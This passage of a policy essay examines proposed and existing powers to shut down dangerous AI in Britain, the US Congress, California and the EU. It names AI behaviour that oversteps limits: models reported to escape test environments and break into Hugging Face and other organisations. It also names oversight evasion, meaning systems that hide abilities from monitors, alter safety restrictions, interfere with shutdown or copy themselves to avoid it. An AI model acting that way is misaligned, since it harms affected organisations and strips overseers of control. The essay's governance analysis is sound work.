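
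An attack could also use machines in several countries. A British shutdown would then remove only part of the system, which might slow the attack or achieve nothing. The effect would depend largely on how such systems spread and how quickly anyone can trace them.

The Cabinet Office's argument shows that a British kill switch would be insufficient, but not that it would be useless. Countries keep the power to close their own airspace even though they cannot ground aircraft abroad. To justify rejecting the power altogether, the government would need to show that a kill switch would do more harm than good.

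Kidron wanted the bill to cover some smaller data centres because an incident at one could seriously affect the economy or daily life. If she is right, a mistaken shutdown order could do the same. An order might also switch off AI that defenders were using against an attack. In two pilot programmes, the government used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. A minister with incomplete information might do more damage than the AI agent the order was meant to stop. These risks are good reasons to set a high threshold for an order and to let courts review it. They would justify giving ministers no shutdown power only if ministers were likely to misuse it or if the emergencies it could help with were very rare.

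Supporters of a shutdown power can accept everything the Cabinet Office said about jurisdiction. Sobel called the power a last resort, so he was not offering it as a complete defence. Byrne's committee writes that "no single approach is sufficient" and concludes that Britain may need five approaches at once, including targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. It lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment among ten gaps in British law.

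The government does not seem to object to emergency orders in principle either. In August the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, had proposed her own amendments to the cyber bill, which refer to directions the government could give "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". This power might cover closing a data centre because of a rogue AI agent, in which case ministers already had something like Sobel's power in their own bill. If it doesn't, they can't have left AI out because they think emergency orders are pointless.

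### The government's own clause

A month after rejecting the kill switch, the government sounded more worried. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, that Britain could not leave it to developers alone to judge and control the dangers of AI. He said ministers were considering how the cyber bill could deal with loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses. They were also starting to plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, when the government would have to find out quickly what had gone wrong and "contain the risks".

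The same day, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The Cabinet Office added that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. This is a reason to settle in advance who may order what, since there may be no time to negotiate with a company once an incident begins.

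Narayan's statement also showed how much AISI depends on goodwill. Ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government, at the King's gathering of AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, to "retain access" to the strongest models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon among others. But the weeks of diplomacy suggest that this access was not secure, and Washington's unpublished framework had left open whether AISI would keep it.

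A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment to the cyber bill. The amendment would help officials understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation (rules they make under an Act of Parliament) and would consult the industry.

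One critic described powers much broader than the modest scheme for investigating accidents suggested above. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion over AI companies anywhere in the world. Officials could inspect a company, test its systems or require it to test its own models, and politicians could impose sanctions if it did not comply. The two accounts are compatible, because officials who want to know why an AI system caused an incident may need to examine the system and its developer. Neither account makes clear how far ministers would go in using the power before anything had gone wrong.

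The clause would reach foreign developers through their British customers, even if the developers had no British office. The cyber bill lets regulators designate a company as a "critical supplier" to an essential service. Smith explains that if an energy company used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. This could apply even to a product built on an open-weight model.

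The number of developers this would cover depends on how freely regulators may designate suppliers. Lord Ravensdale had proposed that regulators should not designate a company merely because it supplied a single operator or public authority, and should first assess whether its failure would put the wider economy or essential services generally at risk. A large AI developer with customers across the economy might still meet his test, but a small company that had adapted an open-weight model for one water supplier probably would not.

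Smith objected mainly to the procedure. The government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left a single Monday as the only real chance to scrutinise it. That is very little time for a measure that would let the British state regulate frontier developers for the first time. Consultation on the secondary legislation may partly make up for this, but Parliament will already have granted the power by then, and MPs and peers can rarely change such rules in detail.

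The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still progressing through Parliament, so ministers did not yet have the new powers. The government proposed the amendment and has a majority in the Commons, so MPs were unlikely to remove it if the Lords had accepted it.

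Byrne's committee published its findings on 18 November, a month after ministers tabled the clause, and still listed the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models as a gap. It may have been counting only laws in force, or it may have thought the clause too narrow. Some other gaps on its list fall well outside a scheme based on critical suppliers. For example, the committee wants controls on how companies train and use models internally, before any customer has them. The prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion was at that stage.

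### Reynolds rejects a duty to test

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that the government would not legally require independent testing of AI models before release. That week, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm, and a summit hosted by the King had produced a set of AI principles. Reynolds said Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models" as a result of legislating, according to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*.

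He also repeated the argument from September. Companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a delay, in China. He said regulating them was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). In his view, having rules but no developers to regulate is as bad as having all the developers and no rules.

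These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If British law could not reach the developers, they could ignore it and would have no reason to keep their models out of Britain. They would stay away only if the law could hurt them, for example through fines or a ban on selling to British customers. So the fear of losing access assumes that a British law would have some force. Britain also has at least one developer to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

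Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as governments do with other imports. A foreign carmaker must meet British safety standards for the cars it sells in Britain, and no one thinks this requires control over its factories abroad. An AI developer would likewise have to let somebody test its model or lose its British customers.

The comparison supports Byrne on legal power, but Reynolds has a reply. Britain can do without a particular model of car, but it would be much worse off without the best AI models, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers abroad would still have them. Smith gives the example of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. In October, OpenAI's tools helped uncover a serious flaw in PHP that British organisations needed to fix as urgently as anyone else. A developer could also launch in the United States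 first and in Britain later. It would lose some revenue for a few months, while British companies and defenders would be using older tools.

Whether developers would do this is an empirical question, and the Centre for the Governance of AI has published a study of delayed releases that bears on it. Reynolds did not have to prove that they would, but his argument depends on that prediction. A law could also reduce the risk, for example by allowing a release to go ahead if the testers had not finished by a fixed date.

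Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, Constantin notes, citing The Guardian. AISI's researchers had recently found that two OpenAI models could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, the kind of warning a government wants before the public has the model. A company may speak more openly to AISI's scientists, who cannot punish it, than to a regulator. If a legal duty applied only to models on sale in Britain, a developer could also delay its British launch and show AISI the model later than it does now.

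This is the best reason to keep AISI's access voluntary, but anyone who gives it is also admitting that the companies, and perhaps the US government, can take the access away. A government that is afraid to regulate in case it loses the companies' cooperation is relying on them heavily, which Narayan had said in October it could not do. Ministers could ask a separate body to enforce the rules and leave AISI to do research, though the companies might not trust the separation.

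### Whether October and December are consistent

On a narrow reading, Reynolds did not contradict the October clause. He rejected a duty that would apply to every frontier model before its release. By Smith's account, the clause would let officials demand a test in particular cases, and it would cover a developer whose customer was important to essential services. The test might come after the model was already on the market. A government could sensibly want this power without imposing a duty on every frontier model.

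Reynolds's reasons are harder to reconcile with the clause. A developer that would keep its models out of Britain to avoid a compulsory test might also do so to avoid inspections and sanctions, especially under a law that leaves the details to ministers. And if no country can legislate for these companies alone, it is odd that his own government had tabled a clause covering developers anywhere in the world.

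Ministers may think the clause is mild enough that no company would leave over it. That would be reasonable, but they would have to abandon the claim that one country cannot act alone. The question would then be how much regulation Britain can impose before developers stay away. The secondary legislation will have to answer that at least provisionally, because it must settle which developers officials may inspect and when they can insist on a test.

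## The case for emergency shutdown powers in Congress and California

Britain's Cabinet Office rejected a kill switch mainly because the strongest models come from companies abroad. American lawmakers do not have that problem because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, so an order from Washington or Sacramento would reach the people who run the models. In 2026 several members of Congress and the governor of California proposed ways to stop a dangerous system quickly, and some of them wanted a public official to be able to order the shutdown. None of the proposals had become law by early December.

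### Why the developer should not decide alone

A developer that suspects one of its models is doing damage has good reasons to stop it, but also reasons to wait. The alarm may be false, and a shutdown cuts off paying customers and attracts journalists, regulators and potential plaintiffs. Much of the damage also falls on other people. Hugging Face and the Australian government had no say in how OpenAI supervised its agents but had to deal with the intrusions. A company that weighs only its own losses will tend to wait longer than the public would want, even if everyone there is honest.

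Waiting is also more dangerous with an AI agent than with most faulty products. A carmaker can take weeks to recall a car with bad brakes, and the number of bad cars will not grow in the meantime. An agent on the open internet might break into more systems or start copies of itself within hours. Officials who only then start looking for legal authority will probably act too late, or use whichever existing law comes closest to fitting.

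In June the closest existing law was export control, which was poorly suited to the danger. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, so a developer that checked users' citizenship could have complied and kept the models running for every American.

The best argument for a shutdown law is that it could settle in advance who may order a shutdown, on what grounds, and how a company can challenge the order. This argument should appeal even to people who distrust the government, because the government has already shown that it will stop a model without such a law.

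The public record does not yet contain a clear case of a developer refusing to stop a system it knew was causing harm. OpenAI deactivated its prototype after the Hugging Face intrusion without an order. The closest case is David Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable, but the two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. A shutdown power would therefore guard against something that has not clearly happened. That is a normal reason to have an emergency power, but it makes the power's drawbacks important, and those depend on how the law is drafted.

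Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, argued that Congress should pass the bill in 2026 because advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a "commonsense safeguard" (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

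### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, has also announced kill-switch legislation in the House. It appears to be separate from the bill by Lieu and his co-sponsor Moran, because Feldgoise and colleagues cite Kean's announcement separately from Lieu's text.

The draft Lieu and Moran bill in the U.S. Congress would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to write rules within 90 days. Each covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

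The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as having a company slow a model, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider whether any measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These provisions partly address a worry from the British debate that a minister trying to stop one AI system might also halt a hospital's operations.

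The draft House bill would let the Secretary order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, so a prediction that a model will become dangerous would not be enough. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering models "that the government deems too dangerous".

The Secretary could also act on an incident without deaths or heavy losses if a model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hid an ability or action from a monitoring system, or was involved in a "loss-of-control scenario". The draft defines that scenario as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and lists changing safety restrictions without permission as an example.

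That definition covers some minor events. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent gives itself access to an off-limits database. Even if the engineer reverses the change a minute later, the agent has altered a safety restriction without permission, so the Secretary could arguably issue an order. The main limit is that the Secretary's action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu says the bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", but the power also covers much less serious incidents.

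There are good reasons to set a low threshold for ordering a shutdown. If the Secretary had to wait for ten deaths, the order would come too late to prevent them. A model that evades monitoring is alarming even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

### Gaps in the draft

The bill might not cover the incident that made it famous, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately searching for a system's flaws. The exclusion is sensible in general, since researchers often tempt a model to misbehave to see whether it will, and they shouldn't have to fear a federal order each time. OpenAI could argue that the test was still running during the break-in. The Secretary could reply that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the models reached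 the open internet, and the draft's requirement that red-teaming take place "in a controlled environment" supports this reading. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence stating that conduct outside the test environment is covered.

It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the prototype involved in that intrusion. The bill applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices. The company must also offer "such technology" to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means any system above the training threshold, OpenAI plainly qualifies and its prototypes are probably covered too. If it means the particular system, the bill would exclude a prototype that no customer uses. It would also exclude a new model in its first months on sale, because the model earned nothing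 the year before. The sponsors presumably intend the broader meaning. The Secretary could also clarify the term when updating the definitions by rule, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year.

The bill's $500 million revenue threshold excludes ordinary businesses. A lawyer told TechTarget that the threshold was "very, very high" and that few companies would reach it. The bill also exempts organisations that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This protects universities, though a free model can still be dangerous.

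The 15-day reporting deadline fits badly with the argument from speed. If an agent can spread within hours, a report two weeks later will help investigators more than anyone trying to stop the agent. The Secretary might hear sooner from an intelligence agency or from a victim such as Hugging Face, which noticed its intruders itself. But the reporting company will usually know most about what its model is doing. A short notice within a day, followed by the full report, would suit an emergency power better.

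The draft also does not require anyone to test the shutdown mechanism. A company must maintain the ability to shut its systems down, and the Secretary must publish voluntary standards for doing so. After a shutdown order, the Secretary would use records, inspections or other means to check that the company had complied. That check might reveal, during an emergency, that the mechanism had failed. The company might still escape punishment, because a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

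A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and tell users how the order might affect them. Keeping the weights would let investigators study what went wrong and let the company restore the model if the order was a mistake. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days.

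A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's revenue from the technology. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep most of its revenue. The Secretary must also give notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a fine, which takes time. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to compel the company to obey, which is a more serious threat to a large developer.

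The Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress, which would be an improvement on June, when the government did not publish its evidence against Fable. But under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies hand over, so outsiders might again be unable to judge whether an order was justified.

### Kennedy's emergency button

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill is probably S. 5417, which Feldgoise and colleagues cite among the kill-switch proposals. Kennedy wants any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the company decide whether to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

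| | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy; probably S. 5417) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Interference with a shutdown instruction; concealment from a monitor; loss of control; or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The company decides; Kennedy has in mind a system that humans can no longer control |
| Covered systems | Trained with over $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million from such technology | Advanced models sold in the United States |
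| Who orders a shutdown | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | No government official |
| What the developer must build | The means to stop a model, end or suspend access, and shut it down | An emergency kill switch |
| What the developer must test | Nothing, though the Secretary checks compliance after an order | Unclear |
| Review | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | No government order to review |
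| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Unclear |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the House, not passed | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate, not passed |

Kennedy's approach avoids giving a politician power over a company's products, which may be why a Republican senator prefers it. But it does little about a developer's reasons to delay a shutdown, since the developer would still make the decision. It may also add little technical ability, since Anthropic's response to the June order showed that at least one leading company could already shut down a service that runs on its own servers. TechTarget notes that some companies have also begun adding similar shutdown provisions to their contracts with AI vendors.

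A law like Kennedy's would not create an emergency shutdown power, but it is still a reasonable first step. It would stop developers from designing products they could not switch off, and it would apply to companies less careful than Anthropic. If an official later gained the power to order a shutdown, the mechanism would already be in place.

Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on the day he introduced it. This procedure lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He feared that an open-ended requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a tool that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would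 only delay action.

Paul's objection is fair against a broad requirement, but Congress can answer it by setting a threshold. Under the Lieu and Moran bill, a medical practice that used a large developer's model would have no duties, since it would neither earn $500 million from the technology nor sell access to it. Paul also told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). That objection is fair too, because a hearing might have exposed drafting problems like those in the House bill. Kennedy could answer that Congress has had plenty of time for hearings. Fox News reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together three years earlier to plan AI legislation, and that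 Congress has added no guardrails to AI development since.

Other senators were drafting a broader bill. It would create a duty of care, which would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a model could prevent some emergencies that a shutdown order can only interrupt, but only if someone finds the danger before release. It would not help with a prototype that escaped from a laboratory.

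Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September the chance of congressional action before the November elections was essentially gone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found senators equally doubtful about Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, and a proposed ban on superintelligence. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

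### A ban instead of a switch

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Sanders and his House partner, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, also want to pause the development of advanced AI.

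Their position rests on a serious doubt that kill switches would work. A switch works only if people notice the danger in time and the system cannot stop them from using it. A system much more capable than its operators might foresee the shutdown, behave well until it had copied itself elsewhere, or persuade someone not to press the button. The Lieu and Moran bill lists hiding from a shutdown mechanism and interfering with a shutdown as grounds for an order, but if a model has already disabled the mechanism, an order to use it may achieve nothing. Kennedy's button is least likely to work in the worst case he describes, where a model improves itself until humans can't control it.

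Someone who accepts these arguments could still doubt the ban. Congress would have to define superintelligence before anyone has built it, and an enforcement agency would have to recognise it during training, when the developer might not know what it was making. A definition based on computing power would be easy to check but might miss a system that needed less of it. One based on abilities would be closer to the concern behind the ban, but might take effect only after a developer had built superintelligence. A pause on all advanced development would avoid some of this difficulty by stopping work well before that point, but it would also stop harmless work. An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue, which a later section examines.

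A ban on superintelligence would not remove the need for a shutdown switch. The models that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, so the ban would not have covered them. The government would also need a way to stop a system that a company built in violation of the ban. Sanders is right that a switch is a poor defence against the most extreme danger, but a weaker system that misbehaves is more likely in the near future, and an order to stop it could well succeed.

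### California's first attempt

California considered a shutdown requirement two years before Congress did. State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The requirement did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded.

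The bill required a developer to have this capability before training began, to write a safety plan describing when it would use the switch, and to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model also had to be able to shut down the customer's resources, so they would have had the means to stop a model if its developer was slow to act.

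SB 1047 gave no official a general power to order a shutdown. The state attorney general could sue a developer and ask a court to intervene, but the company would decide whether to carry out a shutdown in an emergency. The industry still fought the bill, as *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes. The legislature passed it in August 2024.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate, but did not reject the idea of a shutdown mechanism. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. A large model that summarised restaurant reviews would face the same strict standards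 as one that helped to run a power station.

Newsom's other main objection concerned evidence. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and where they were heading, and he thought rules for such a young technology had to be adaptable. He did agree that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and was willing for the state to act without Congress.

The criticism of the threshold also applies to the Lieu and Moran bill, which uses the same $100 million threshold for computing power. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models for less, a fixed threshold will not cover those models. The House bill handles this better than a fixed threshold would, because the Secretary must revisit the definitions every year and may consider what a model can do.

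### From a veto to a shutdown power

In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which the next section covers. On 18 September 2026, two days after Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he took up the kill switch again in Executive Order N-9-26. He asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. The order imposed no new rules on AI companies.

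Governor Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Together, the laws could supply the outside experts that compulsory testing would need.

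The recommendations came on 18 November, from the state's Government Operations Agency. It had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside advisers, among them Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and law. They go much further than the bill Newsom vetoed:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each write its own.
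- Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The proposal for testing at every stage would cover models like the Hugging Face prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release. The word "verified" means somebody would have to check the shutdown procedure before an order, whereas under the House draft nobody would learn whether it works until afterward.

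The cap on RSI addresses a danger that a shutdown order may come too late to stop. If each model designs a better one and the process runs quickly, people may lose track of how the newest model works before any incident prompts them to respond. But the phrase "without human input" is hard to apply. AI systems already write much of the code at the leading companies, while people set goals and review results. A company could have one engineer approve each step and argue that it was not engaged in RSI, even if the engineer no longer understood the steps. A useful cap would have to be based on how much of the work people actually direct, or how fast models are improving, and both are hard to measure from outside the company.

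### How far the plan meets Newsom's own objections

The proposal answers Newsom's complaint about model size most clearly. Baseline standards would apply to all AI developers, so a small company with a dangerous model would no longer be exempt just because the model was cheap to train. The state would still have to decide which models are powerful enough to need the full programme of independent tests, and a threshold based on computing power alone would again miss dangerous models that are cheap to train.

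The plan leaves his complaint about use largely unanswered. Standards that bind every developer, whatever its product does, seem more open to that criticism than SB 1047, which was limited to models costing $100 million. Tests during deployment could take account of how people use a model, and the state could write light standards for low-risk uses such as restaurant reviews, but the governor's summary of the plan includes neither.

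When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, supporters of a shutdown duty had to rely mostly on forecasts. The governor's office now points to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. These incidents support monitoring, testing and a tested way to stop a model. They are weaker evidence on whether a state official would issue an order at the right time, and they do not establish how dangerous recursive self-improvement would be or where to set a cap. That part of the plan still depends on a forecast, which may be sound.

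A state body that sets standards can adapt them as the technology changes. Newsom had also worried that strict rules would hold back useful innovation. Nick Maduros, head of the Government Operations Agency, now says that safety and innovation are "two sides of the same coin". He is surely right about some safety measures, since customers do not want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. But a cap on RSI is meant to slow a kind of progress, and California should defend it on that basis.

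The recommendations have no legal force. The legislature would have to turn them into a bill, decide what counts as an emergency and specify how a company could challenge an order. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign the bill. Congress could also intervene. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would override state AI laws.

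## Standing legal duties in the European Union, US states and South Korea

The European Union already has much of what Newsom's advisers recommended in November. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, and a regulator has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. California and South Korea have narrower laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All these laws rest on the view that developers should know their duties before anything goes wrong, and that a government should not have to rely on emergency orders or requests that a company may refuse.

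The European Commission, the EU's executive, said when it began enforcing AI Act rules that it wants people and businesses to have confidence that AI is safe as it becomes more capable and a larger part of daily life (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It listed risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also mentioned "AI acting outside human control" as a recent public concern, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

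Preparing regulators for emergencies is a stronger argument for standing duties than public confidence. An official who first hears of a model during an emergency has to find out what it is, who runs it and what its developer already knew, whereas a regulator that has supervised the developer for a year should have most of this on file. Companies also benefit, because they can read the rules before they spend money on training. Anthropic, by contrast, learned in June what Washington required of it from a letter that arrived late on a Friday afternoon. The same duties apply whether or not the government likes a company.

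### Which models the AI Act covers

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The Commission can add a model trained with less computation if it has equivalent abilities or impact, and can change the threshold as technology develops. This partly addresses Newsom's complaint that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one, although the Commission would first have to identify the small model.

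A developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to Recital 112 in the Act's explanatory preamble. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they should often have to notify the office before a model exists.

Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a guide that companies can follow to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

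The developer must test the model but does not need the Commission's approval to release it. Companies that sign the Code also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A signatory has therefore agreed to stop if it finds an unacceptable risk, although it makes the initial judgement itself.

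Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta had not signed by May, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A company that does not sign must show another adequate way of complying and can expect more questions from the Commission.

### From an information request to a withdrawal

In its guidance on the new enforcement powers, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the office may use formal powers where talks are not sufficient. Much of the daily work may therefore look like the voluntary cooperation between developers and Britain's AISI, but unlike AISI, the AI Office can require a developer to cooperate if it refuses.

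The mildest formal step is a request for documents or information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for giving a false or incomplete answer.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The European Commission convened a special meeting of this panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement.

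The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93, which lets it request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments in talks beforehand, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

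Christoph describes these powers as an escalating sequence, but the text does not always require the Commission to take every step. Under Article 93, only a demand to reduce a risk expressly requires an earlier evaluation, which must have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may ask for a withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, it could arguably skip the evaluation, though it would need evidence that could survive a court challenge.

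Even a quick withdrawal would differ from a kill switch, because the developer would have to stop offering the model in the EU but could keep running it on American servers for its own researchers and for customers elsewhere. Sorting customers by location is also much easier than sorting them by nationality, which the June order required Anthropic to do. A recall goes further than a withdrawal, because the Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling a product that customers already have. This would be practical for a service on the developer's own servers but not for open-weight models.

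Article 55 also does not require a developer to build or test a shutdown mechanism. If a company ignores a request to withdraw a model, the Commission has to pursue a fine, which requires a hearing and may lead to a long court case. By comparison, the Lieu and Moran bill would let the US Attorney General ask a court to compel compliance. The EU AI Act is better suited to finding a dangerous model in advance than to stopping an agent that is already attacking a hospital.

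### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission used its new powers to request information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during a test. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

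Henna Virkkunen, the technology Commissioner, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

The Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

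This would be far too slow in an emergency, since the intrusions happened in the summer, but it is fairly quick for regulation. Christoph notes that under an earlier EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first cases within months, but none of them led to a fine in the first year.

The AI Office also has few people to do this work. The unit that holds the new powers had 36 staff in July, according to The Next Web, and Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety among the office's 140 staff. Britain's AISI, which cannot compel anyone, has more than twice as many technical specialists. Christoph cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Until the office grows, it will depend heavily on developers' own tests and on outside experts.

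### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, and the answer could decide the investigations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October.

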